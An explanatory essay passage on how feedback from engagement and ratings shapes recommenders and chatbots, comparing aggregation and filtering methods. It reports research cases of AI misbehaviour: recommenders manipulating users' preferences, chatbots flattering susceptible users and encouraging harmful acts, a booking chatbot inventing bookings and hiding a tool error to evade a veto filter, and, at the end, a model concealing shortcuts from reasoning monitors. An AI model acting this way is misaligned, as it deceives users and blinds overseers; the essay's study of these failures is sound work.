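The middle stage increases total clicks despite its poor start. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average from the strongly left-wing user. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push this user to the 75% limit, they would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A recommender that looked only one article ahead would never show this user the right-wing articles, because a left-wing article is more likely to get the next click.

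Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They say a policy tampers if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. This test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are good.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so its results don't show how easily real people change. A crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most-clicked source, scored nearly as well as the manipulative policy. A developer could therefore give up the manipulative policy with little loss in performance, yet repeated training kept producing it.

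The same paper describes earlier work by Krueger and colleagues, who distinguished two ways a system can shift its audience in its own favour: changing the users it has, or attracting more users who are easy to please. The second could raise depth at Meta without changing any individual user. The paper also describes a 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues to change the training objective to discourage such shifts. They model users' preferences explicitly, which is difficult because tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. A system that ignored every change in taste would keep showing children's cartoons to a teenager.

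### Training directly on watch time

Companies now apply reinforcement learning to users' behaviour at large scale. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the OneRec Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender for two apps with 400 million daily users. It learns directly from how long people watch and whether they press "dislike", whereas an earlier version learned from a reward model.

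Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the team compares each viewing with the same person's history of videos of similar length. A viewing of a one-minute clip scores 0.9 if it lasted longer than 90% of that person's viewings of such clips. The top quarter of viewings in each training batch count as good examples and get a value of +1. Disliked videos get −1, and everything else is excluded.

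Comparing people with themselves removes one advantage of heavy users, because a person who always watches to the end no longer looks more satisfied than one who skips a lot. But roughly a quarter of each person's viewings should reach the top group, so someone who watches 200 videos still supplies about 20 times as many good examples as someone who watches 10. The method doesn't correct for dislikes in this way, so people who readily press the dislike button will supply more of the bad examples.

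In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, the complete new system, which also had a new architecture, raised time spent in the two apps by 0.47% and 0.74%. The measure of how long people remain users over seven days rose by only 0.07% and 0.03%. As with version 13 of Meta's chatbot, most of the gain was in how much people used the product rather than in whether they came back.

The choice of reward affected comments much more than time spent. In a separate comparison on the main app, training on watch time and dislikes raised time spent by 0.30% and comments by 0.9%. Training on a reward model that combined several goals raised time spent by 0.27% and comments by 15.5%. A developer who measured only time spent would have missed the difference in comments.

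Some drawbacks appeared outside the main measures. When the team sent all requests in a 1% test group to the new system, likes, comments and similar reactions rose by about 10 to 29%, but views of videos with little viewing history fell by 45% on one app and 37% on the other.

The team argues that real feedback avoids reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in a reward model. That is right, and real feedback would have helped with a failure like version 12's. But it does not address the difference between watching something and being glad to have watched it, which Milli and colleagues measured.

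### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Recommenders and chatbots share the features that let a minority of users dominate what a system learns. Both learn from behaviour that is very unevenly spread across people, both can adapt to what they know about a person, and companies judge both by average changes in short tests. The recommender studies are therefore good evidence about measures of success, but weaker evidence about what a chatbot would do to score well on them.

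A recommender can only choose from things that already exist. It can encourage a gambler's habit only if somebody has made a video that encourages gambling, and other people can see that video, report it and have it taken down. A chatbot can write the encouragement itself, tailored to the gambler's debts and excuses, and nobody else may ever read it. Moderators at a video company can review the thousand most-watched videos, but they have no equivalent list for a chatbot because almost every reply is new.

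Chatbots also differ from recommenders in how far ahead they plan, and this difference may favour chatbots. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation could increase its reward by annoying users early on, because the reward covered the whole session. Nie and colleagues train on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so the model has much less incentive to influence users now for a later gain. But they still choose which version to release based on a week of engagement. That test favours a candidate that happens to make people more dependent over several days, even though no training step optimised for effects that far ahead.

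Milli and colleagues also had a baseline that no chatbot developer has, the latest tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow. A chatbot test compares the new model with the old one, which earlier rounds of engagement training have shaped. If version 14 flatters people as much as version 13 did, the test shows no change.

### What other measures give up

Several measures reduce the influence of heavy users. The table shows how three possible changes to the chatbot with 20 heavy users and 980 light ones score on four of these measures.

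| Measure | Heavy users double their time | Heavy users double theirs, everyone else spends 10% less | 20 light users go from 10 minutes to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | +29% | +22% | +7% |
| Mean, counting at most 60 minutes per user | 0% | −9% | +9% |
| Median time | 0% | −10% | 0% |
| Average of each user's percentage change | +2% | −8% | +10% |

The middle column gives the strongest reason to stop using the plain mean. By that measure, a version that 98% of people use less is a large success, while by the other three measures it is a failure.

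**Capped time** works well against extreme use, but only above the cap. In the last column, 20 people start spending an hour a day with the chatbot, and the capped mean rewards this more than the plain mean does. A lower cap would help, but it would treat a short visit and a long, useful one as equal.

**The median** is unaffected by both kinds of heavy use and by nearly everything else that happens to fewer than half of users. If 400 of the light users halved their time because they found the chatbot much worse, the median would still be 10 minutes. A developer who trained for the median would have no reason to get the recipe right for the person with a nut allergy.

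**Per-user averages** give each person equal weight, however much they use the product. For time, this means comparing people with their own past, which leaves out new users and makes an increase from one minute to five look enormous. For ratings, it means averaging each person's ratings first and then averaging over people. This only partly corrects the imbalance, because people who never rate are still not counted. In the earlier example, where 2% of users supply 50.5% of the ratings, suppose people decide independently whether to rate each message. Nearly all of the 200 heavy users will then rate something in a week, but only about 940 of the 9,800 others will, so the 2% still have 17.5% of the weight. Averages of this kind are also noisier, since one person's single careless thumbs-down counts as much as another person's fifty ratings.

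All of these are better targets than the mean, but a measure that heavy users can't move is also poor at detecting harm to them. In the first column of the table, 20 people go from over three hours a day to nearly seven, but the capped mean and the median don't change. A developer who adopts one of these measures should separately track how the heaviest users are doing.

To collect **reflective ratings**, the developer keeps the same calculation but asks people whether they want more replies like this one, or whether the time was well spent. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that the answers would differ usefully from engagement, but also that people will ask for agreement, which in a chatbot means sycophancy. A user may sincerely want to hear that the café is a good idea, and say so in a survey. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical, so most companies can use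 the answers only to check or adjust a measure based on behaviour. Milli and colleagues mention one such method, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want.

**Delayed ratings** come closest to measuring benefit. Six months later, the café's owner knows much more about how good the advice was. By then, though, the developer may have replaced the model several times, many users will have left, and those who remain may not remember which of fifty replies persuaded them. The people who fared worst are perhaps the least likely to answer. A delay of about a week loses fewer people and still lets the initial pleasure of being agreed with wear off.

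Some recommender researchers use return visits as a substitute measure, on the theory that people come back to what they value on reflection. This is reasonable for a tool that plans trips or fixes code, but much less so for a companion chatbot, because people who depend on it also come back every day. Days of use are still a safer target than minutes or messages, since each user can contribute at most seven a week, but a developer would need to ask at least some daily users whether they are glad they came back.

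## Combining feedback from different users

Developers have to combine many people's ratings into a single score before they can train a model on them. They usually take the mean, but a few extreme or very active raters can shift it a lot. Robust aggregation methods from statistics limit this influence. These methods work well when many different people rate the same reply, but chatbot users mostly rate replies that nobody else has seen.

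### A hundred ratings of one change

Suppose a developer changes how a chatbot replies, and 100 users rate the change on a scale from −50 to +50. Ninety-eight rate it 0 because it makes no difference to them, and the other two rate it +50.

The **mean** is 1, so training on it favours the change. The **median**, the middle rating when all are sorted, is 0. A **trimmed mean** drops a fixed share of the ratings from each end and averages the rest. Dropping 5% from each end removes both +50s and gives 0, but dropping only 1% leaves one and gives about 0.5. The developer therefore has to guess in advance how many unusual raters there are.

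A **cap on each user's total weight** has an effect only when some users rate more than once. Without the cap, if the two enthusiasts each submit 60 ratings, their 120 ratings outnumber the 98 zeros, and even the median becomes 50.

| Method | Everyone rates once | The two users rate 60 times each | Only the two users see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 27.5 | 50 |
| Median | 0 | 50 | 50 |
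| Trimmed mean (5% off each end) | 0 | 27.8 | 50 |
| Mean, one vote per user | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Median, one vote per user | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Regularised median, one vote per user | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Giving each user one vote and then taking the median deals with both extreme and frequent raters, as long as other people have rated the change too. (The regularised median in the last row is a newer method for cases where they haven't.)

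A thumbs-up doesn't record how strongly a user feels. In a product with only thumbs ratings, users with strong feelings influence the training data through how often and how consistently they rate. Capping the number of ratings counted per user therefore limits a minority's influence more than taking a median does.

The median also has the drawback seen in the nut allergy example. If the change gives the two users a safer recipe but mildly annoys the other 98, who rate it −0.1, the mean is still about 0.9 but the median is −0.1.

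### Replies that few people have rated

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies votes on huge collections, such as online videos, where each voter scores only a few items. If no honest voter has scored an item, a single dishonest one decides its median. The paper therefore requires that removing any one voter change an item's score by at most some amount $L$. Under this condition, which neither the mean nor the median meets, ten dishonest voters can move a score by at most $10L$.

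Their regularised median does. It picks the score $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s rating. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, and the first term pulls the score towards 0. If two people rate an item +50 and nobody else rates it, each of them pulls the score up with a force of 1 and the first term pulls it down with a force of $z/L$. The forces balance at $z = 2L$, so with $L = 1$ the score is 2. It would take 50 such voters to raise it to 50.

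This protection requires more people to vote. Another method from Allouah and colleagues returns the ordinary mean of everyone's ratings, but only once enough people have voted. With ratings between −50 and +50 and $L = 1$, 400 voters are enough, and halving $L$ doubles that number. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, a full voting system with a strict limit lost only a little accuracy when everyone was honest, and dishonest voters affected it much less than the same system without the limit. But the simulated honest voters all agreed on how good the items were and differed only in how they used the scale. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no method with such a limit can also guarantee that a majority gets its way when people disagree about the items themselves.

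They also found a problem with rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, which a developer might do because some people rate generously and others harshly. This fails when people have rated different things. If someone happened to see only good replies, their rating of the least good one would become a 0.

A chatbot developer could apply the same limit to kinds of conversation instead of videos, keeping rewards near zero until many different people have rated a kind. This would weaken the incentive to target a very small group. In the earlier calculation with a drift penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.8 raised the rate of a harmful reply from 0.1% of conversations to 75%. If the limit shrank the gap to 0.2, the rate would rise only to about 0.7%. The size of a recognisable group affects the best policy under this method, unlike under the group-weighted average. A group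 of 20 people couldn't reach its full score, but a group of 50,000 easily could, so the method does little about a 2% minority in a large product.

### What reward models do with disagreement

Reward models trained on comparisons already ignore some of the information about how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways that aren't recorded in the reward model's input, the model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In the example where 98 users rate the change −0.1, the change loses 98 comparisons out of 100, and the two users' +50 counts for no more than a +0.1 would.

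One paper gives the example of an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that leave it out. This saves most users a few seconds but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

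In the café case, nine-tenths of users slightly prefer frankness. Switching from thumbs to comparisons solves the problem only if those users show their preference consistently. Suppose they pick the frank reply 52% of the time, because they barely notice the difference, and the susceptible tenth pick the flattering one 90% of the time. Flattery then wins about 52% of all comparisons.

The result can also depend on which other replies are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a frank reply to a flattering one and a flattering one to a gushing one, while the other 40% rank them flattering, gushing, frank. The frank reply wins 60% of its comparisons. The flattering reply wins 40% against the frank one and 100% against the gushing one, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score even though most raters prefer the frank reply. If the developer had left out the gushing reply, the frank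 one would have won. Raters can exploit this by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below replies they like less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply. One version gives every reply a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

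where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that raters disagree for reasons the model can't see.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed. The model's predicted means accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% on the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% on both together. The lower combined figure indicates that the model detected the conflict. The researchers then scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted spread. On prompts designed to extract harmful content, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version using this cautious scoring. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68%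 to 66%.

If a change is judged by the bottom 1% of its ratings, two users who rate it +50 can't get it adopted when the other 98 rate it 0, because its score is still 0. Two users who rate it −50 can block it, though. This is useful when they have an allergy and the reply is a careless recipe, but harmful when they want validation and the reply is a frank answer.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may misreport what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, described here as one who cares only about warmth and one who cares only about accuracy. Reply A scores ½ on both qualities, and reply B scores ¾ on warmth and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so training favours A. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy, A's total drops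 to ½ and training favours B. This raises the first rater's value from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second's from ½ to 0.

A single rater who misreports their preferences can provably make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Complete protection also has a large drawback, since with $k$ raters, a method that never rewards misreporting may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a rule that never rewards misreporting must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

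One compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately, as weights on features such as warmth and accuracy, and take the median weight for each feature. The method then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. A rater gains little by exaggerating, because making an extreme weight more extreme doesn't change the median.

The method needs a lot of data from every person. Its error bound contains the term $k\sqrt{d/n}$, for $k$ raters, $d$ features and $n$ ratings per person. With 100 raters, each would have to supply well over 10,000 ratings per feature before the bound became informative, and most chatbot users rate almost nothing. The method may do better in practice than its bound, but the paper is purely theoretical.

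Strategic misreporting is also the smaller part of the problem here. Susceptible users sincerely like the flattering reply, so a method that encourages honest ratings would not change theirs.

### The number of bad ratings and their share

Hillel and colleagues also tested how far ordinary feedback dilutes bad ratings, by varying the number of each separately. The effect of the bad ratings depended mainly on their number and much less on their share. In one series, deliberately bad ratings favoured false financial news, and the model then had to choose between a true and a false statement. A model trained without any bad ratings chose the false one 34% of the time, because small models guess a lot on such questions. A model trained with 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false one 73% of the time.

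The researchers suggest that the bad ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and so does little to cancel them. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a group's influence depends on its share of the feedback in the conversations it affects, not its share of the whole dataset.

When the model had to answer in its own words, the effect was much weaker. On false news and an invented animal, even 2,000 bad ratings out of 5,000 had no visible effect, and a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 bad ratings out of 2,000. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a behavior a model already has than to teach it a new claim. If so, flattery would probably respond to bad ratings more like insecure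 code than like the invented animal, since chat models already flatter.

The main results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, cross-checked on another of the same size. The training method also seems to matter. On the invented animal, the researchers report a rate of 51 to 65% in the forced-choice test with KTO, but 11% with a method based on paired comparisons. They call the effects comparable, but the gap seems too large for that.

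If a developer caps each user's share of the ratings, the number each user may supply rises as the dataset grows. In a dataset of a million ratings, a 0.1% cap allows 1,000 per user, ten times the number that was enough in the forced-choice test. A limit of five ratings per person on any one topic stays the same as the dataset grows, and supplying 100 ratings on a topic would take at least 20 accounts.

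### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes uses a stricter rule than a median. An early version published any note that 84% of raters found helpful, which a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement, which predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

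Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm estimates from past ratings. If one political side loves a note and the other hates it, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for most of its ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is high only if people with different viewpoints like the note, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

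*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that $i_n$ is roughly an average of the ratings, weighting every rater equally, after the algorithm has removed the effects of generosity and viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the algorithm in effect adds about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note, which puts notes with few ratings at a disadvantage. If a note's corrected ratings average 0.8, two raters give it an $i_n$ of about 0.15, and it takes nine to reach the threshold of 0.40.

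Wojcik and colleagues found that this method was more likely than the supermajority rule to choose notes that people of different politics considered helpful. People who saw the notes were also less likely to share the posts. But the method leaves most notes unpublished. According to Laprevotte, X publishes 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post. In a sample of about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other requirement, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. The method also lets a minority block notes. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep a helpful note from appearing.

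Other platforms have copied the idea. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar test of agreement and adds that a person's ratings count only after the first ten. A chatbot developer would have trouble using that rule. Users of Google's coding assistant gave so few ratings that at most 20 of the 372 could have qualified. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes how X can also give negative feedback to people who rated a note as helpful if the note ends up with a very low score. In a chatbot, this would discourage people with unusual but legitimate needs from rating at all.

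Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using this kind of feedback to train language models to write notes for a varied audience. A chatbot could train on a similar score, but a single scale of viewpoints might not separate a 2% minority that wants validation from other users. If politics divides raters more than anything else, the algorithm will place them by politics, and that minority will be scattered along the whole scale.

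### When only one group sees the reply

All these methods compare different people's ratings of the same thing. But a chatbot that targets susceptible users shows the flattering reply only to them, as in the last column of the table, so all the ratings of that reply come from them. Taking the median, trimming the ratings or capping each person's weight still leaves the result up to that group. A model that predicts a spread of scores would show no disagreement, and Community Notes' test would have no ratings from the other side to use.

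Using the median can even strengthen the incentive to flatter when the model has only an imperfect cue to who is susceptible. In the earlier example, a cue appeared in the conversations of 120 susceptible users and 98 other people. If the 120 rate a flattering reply +50 and the 98 rate it −50, the mean is only about 5, a weak incentive to flatter. The median is 50, a strong incentive, because it ignores the objections of the 98.

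A developer can partly avoid this by taking the median over users for each version of the chatbot, instead of over ratings for each kind of reply. If a new version flatters only two users in 100, the other 98 report no change and the median change is 0. Targeting those two users then neither raises nor lowers the version's score, so it is not rewarded but not penalized either. The developer also gets only one number per version, which is too little to train on.

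### Asking people outside the group

The remedy is to show these replies to people who would not normally see them. If 98 other users read the conversation and the flattering reply and each rate the reply −10, the mean falls from 50 to −8.8 and the median falls to −10.

If outsiders dislike a reply as strongly as susceptible users like it, the outsiders' ratings need more than half the weight in conversations with susceptible users before training stops favouring the reply. These conversations are hard to find. If they make up 2% of the total, a developer who samples at random has to send outsiders 25,000 conversations to get 500 relevant ones. It would be more efficient to pick conversations in which the chatbot's reply changes a lot when the developer removes the user's profile.

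Community Notes relies on outside raters with little difficulty because its posts and notes are public. A chatbot conversation about a relapse or a gambling debt is private, and the lines that show a user is susceptible may be the ones that person would least like a stranger to read. Asking for consent helps, but users who agree may differ from those who don't. Removing personal details can also remove the reason a reply is harmful. Williams and colleagues' harm judge had this problem because it couldn't see users' traits.

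Invented conversations avoid the privacy problem. The developer has people write openings that contain suspected cues, then has outsiders judge the chatbot's replies. This works only for cues that somebody has thought of. An automated veto can be applied to real conversations without showing them to another person, but it also has weaknesses.

Outsiders may also know too little about the user's situation. The well-off students who see no use for the Pell Grant may not understand why poorer students need it, and someone without an allergy may find a recipe's allergy precautions fussy. Raters who never pray could give poor marks to a prayer the chatbot wrote at a devout user's request.

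It should help to ask outsiders whether a reply served the person who got it, not whether they would have liked it themselves. If the two groups still disagree, the developer needs a third opinion, preferably from someone who knows the subject, such as a dietitian for the recipe or an addiction counsellor for the relapse. Always siding with the outsiders would repeat the problem in the Pell Grant example.

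### Raising the worst-off group

Another family of methods addresses the opposite worry, that training neglects minorities. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe two fundamentally different approaches that are both called "robust". Classical robust statistics tries to remove the effect of contaminated data, while distributionally robust optimisation assumes that conditions may be worse than the data suggest and prepares for the worst case. When developers treat each group of users as a possible case, the second approach gives the most weight to the group doing worst.

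In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

Their method sorts users into groups by how they rate. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains the models on their new members and repeats. Training then aims for

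$$\max_\pi \min_u R_u(\pi),$$

where $R_u$ is group $u$'s average reward. At each step it works on whichever group currently has the lowest.

With the new method, the smaller group preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 56 to 60% of the time across three sets of preferences. With a single reward model trained on ten-to-one data, the figure was about 45%. This comparison unfairly favours the new method, because it seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Its advantage over a single reward model trained on equal groups was only two to eight points. GPT-4 stood in for the raters and also judged the replies. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance.

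*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no separate reward model but requires knowing each person's group in advance. The method repeatedly increases the weight of groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. It also corrects for group size, so a group with 2% of the data gains weight as fast as one with 98% if its errors are as large. On survey data about opinions around the world, this improved results for the worst-served groups.

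Both methods are harder to use on real people. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models takes a lot of computation and that balancing them makes training unstable. Real groups may also be much less distinct than simulated ones. Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorted all its simulated users correctly within four rounds. But when Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 real annotators into two groups, the accuracy of their reward models rose only from 52.1% to 52.7% and 53.2%. This was a small preliminary study with a weak model, but it suggests that real people's preferences don't form clear clusters.

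The more serious problem is that these methods help any group with low ratings, whatever it wants. In the café case, frank replies please 62% of ordinary users and 10% of susceptible ones, so the susceptible group is worse off. If the chatbot can recognise susceptible users, maximising the lowest approval rate means flattering them in at least 65% of conversations. If it can't, the best policy flatters everyone 62% of the time, which brings both groups to about 59.5% approval. The susceptible group's size doesn't affect these results. With ordinary averaging, a group of 2% was too small to make the chatbot flatter everyone, but here one user in 10,000 would be enough if the developer counted such users as a separate group.

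People can also gain by appearing worse off than they are, and Kleine Buening and colleagues confirm that *MaxMin-RLHF* can be exploited this way. A group that gives every reply a thumbs-down would remain the worst-off group, so the developer would keep prioritizing it whatever the chatbot did.

### How a designer might choose

A fixed limit on how many ratings each person can contribute is worth having under either aim. It has few drawbacks, and it keeps a few people's ratings from being treated as the views of everyone who shares their situation.

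A median or a test of agreement makes sense when different kinds of people see the same replies, as they do when they ask for a capital city or for code that sorts a list. When the reply depends on who is asking, these methods offer little protection, and outside judgement is worth the expense. If a developer can't get such judgement for conversations about a topic like addiction, the safest choice is probably to leave users' ratings of those conversations out of the reward.

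Giving extra weight to a neglected group's feedback is easiest to justify when the developer can define the group by something other than its ratings and can check that a higher reward means better service. Welsh speakers are a good example, because a fluent speaker can confirm that the answers in Welsh have improved. Groups that an algorithm finds in the ratings are riskier, because people who reward flattery form the kind of cluster it detects.

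Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that aiming only at the worst-off group may be too conservative, and also explore balancing that group against the average. Even a small weight on the worst-off group can change which policy scores best. In the café case with 2% susceptible users whom the chatbot can't recognise, flattering everyone earns 2.4 points less average approval than being frank with everyone, but it raises the approval of whichever group is worst off from 10% to 58%. If the developer's score is a weighted average of the two figures, flattery wins once the worst-off group's approval gets more than about 5% of the weight. A developer who wants to use such a weight should first find out why the group is unhappy.

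## Filtering conversations and adding safety data during training

If only susceptible users see a harmful reply, changing how ratings are combined does little to stop training from rewarding it. A developer who still wants to train on user feedback may instead add examples of good behaviour to the training data or use a second model to remove harmful conversations from it. Both methods had disappointing results in the simulations.

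### Adding safety data

In every round of training, Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. The researchers used the chosen replies as good examples and the rejected ones as bad examples, hoping to keep the chatbot from trying out the most harmful kinds of reply. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but made little difference overall, even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix. A second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, was not much better.

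Training with safety data made the therapy chatbot much less sycophantic on standard benchmarks, but the chatbot still encouraged users' harmful behaviour. A developer who checked these scores would probably conclude that the safety data had fixed the problem.

One likely reason for the failure is that the safety data and the users' ratings come from different conversations. A model can learn to refuse a stranger who asks how to pick a lock and still tell a dependent user to go on gambling. In the earlier calculation, the best reply in each context depends only on the rewards in that context, so safety examples from other contexts help only as far as the model generalises from them. Raising the share of safety examples to 75% may slow learning from users' ratings, but the researchers trained until the ratings stopped rising.

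By this reasoning, safety data should work better if they include the kinds of users and situations the model targets, for example a dependent user close to a relapse who gets a firm reply. Good examples for independent users alone would not be enough, and might even sharpen the targeting, as clean data did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. But the developer would have to know which cues to include, and the model can pick up cues as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

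### Four kinds of filter

A veto model is a second model that removes conversations it judges harmful from the training data. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, because an outsider should easily see that a chatbot ought not to praise a theft, however much the user liked the reply. They tried four designs:

- **Plain prompt.** The veto model answers yes or no to whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, problematic and inappropriate.
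- **Written principles.** It checks the replies against a long list of rules on matters such as honesty, privacy and discrimination.
- **Five-point score.** It rates harm from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and removed any conversation that scored above 2.
- **Vetoed examples as negatives.** It uses the plain prompt, but the rejected conversations become bad examples for training instead of disappearing.

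Filtering often reduced harm, but no design was clearly the best. Combining the five-point score with negative examples did not provide the full benefits of both. Williams and colleagues note that the therapy chatbot scored roughly 2 before any feedback training, which would have made a stricter threshold hard to use.

The results depended more on the setting than on the design:

| Setting | What the filter removed | What the chatbot still learned |
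|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Most harmful conversations | To encourage harmful behaviour |
| Political questions | Most harmful conversations | To agree with harmful views |
| Booking | False claims about bookings | To steer users away from booking |
| Action advice | Only some of the harmful advice | To nudge users towards harmful actions |

Filtering by written principles can also remove useful conversations. One principle in the experiment was that the chatbot should not offer medical or financial advice. Read literally, this rule would exclude the frank reply about the café's rent and staff as well as the flattering one.

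These runs trained the chatbot on feedback from susceptible users, and in therapy talk the share of vetoed conversations eventually rose to almost 100%, which a developer would notice. If only 2% of users were susceptible and the chatbot targeted them alone, the same change would raise the veto rate by at most two percentage points.

### How the booking chatbot got past the filter

In one booking conversation, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. The booking tool returns an error. The original chatbot mentions a technical issue and offers to try again. After ordinary feedback training, it claims to have found the information and invents dates and a price of $50. After training with a filter, it agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass, but it doesn't mention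 the error.

This setup favored the veto model, which was shown the failed tool call and given hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The researchers had expected filtering to work in all four settings, except in a version of the booking task where the veto model was not shown the tool call.

The filter changed which replies could earn a reward. Replies that admitted the error still got poor ratings, and the filter now removed those that falsely claimed success. Replies that discouraged the user got good ratings and usually passed the filter, so training made them more likely. Their advice also looks considerate because it addresses a worry the user raised.

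This is arguably better for the user than a pass that doesn't exist, but it is harder for the developer to detect. Someone with a false booking will find out and complain, while someone who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed.

### Why mild examples are enough

Filtering failed on therapy talk and political questions for a different reason. The conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, yet a chatbot trained on them became consistently harmful. Among the replies that passed, users rated the mildly indulgent ones above the frank ones, and Williams and colleagues think the chatbot extrapolated from that preference to more indulgent replies.

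For example, suppose replies to susceptible users come in five levels of indulgence, and the filter removes everything from level 3 upwards. Training on the remaining conversations quadruples the likelihood of level 2 relative to level 1. If the model learns this as a general tendency, the likelihood of each higher level relative to the one below it also quadruples.

| Level of indulgence | Before training | After training |
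|---|---|---|
| 1 (frank) | 70% | 22% |
| 2 (mildly indulgent) | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 4% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 5 (openly harmful) | 0.1% | 8% |

Levels 3 to 5 rise from 5% of replies to 46%, though the training data contained no examples of them. A model that treated the levels as unrelated would only shift replies between levels 1 and 2, and a real model presumably falls between these two cases.

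The experiment doesn't prove that extrapolation was the whole cause, since the veto model also let some harmful conversations through. If the explanation is right, a developer who removes every harmful example still has to make sure that the ratings don't consistently favour the slightly worse of two acceptable replies. That is much harder to check, because each reply looks fine by itself.

Using vetoed conversations as bad examples should counteract this by training the chatbot directly against the higher levels, but only where the veto model detects the harm. The developer could also filter by topic instead of by reply. Dropping every conversation about gambling would remove both the frank and the indulgent replies, leaving no comparisons between them in the data. In the simulations, harmful behaviour carried over to topics outside the training data, so this would probably be only a partial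 fix. The chatbot would also learn nothing from users about how to discuss gambling well.

The developer could also run the same filter on replies before users see them. It would have blocked most of the harmful replies in therapy conversations and political questions, so it would have protected users much better than it protected the training. But if almost all of a therapy chatbot's replies fail the check, it can send very few of them.

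### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a related problem in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every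 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept writing about shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

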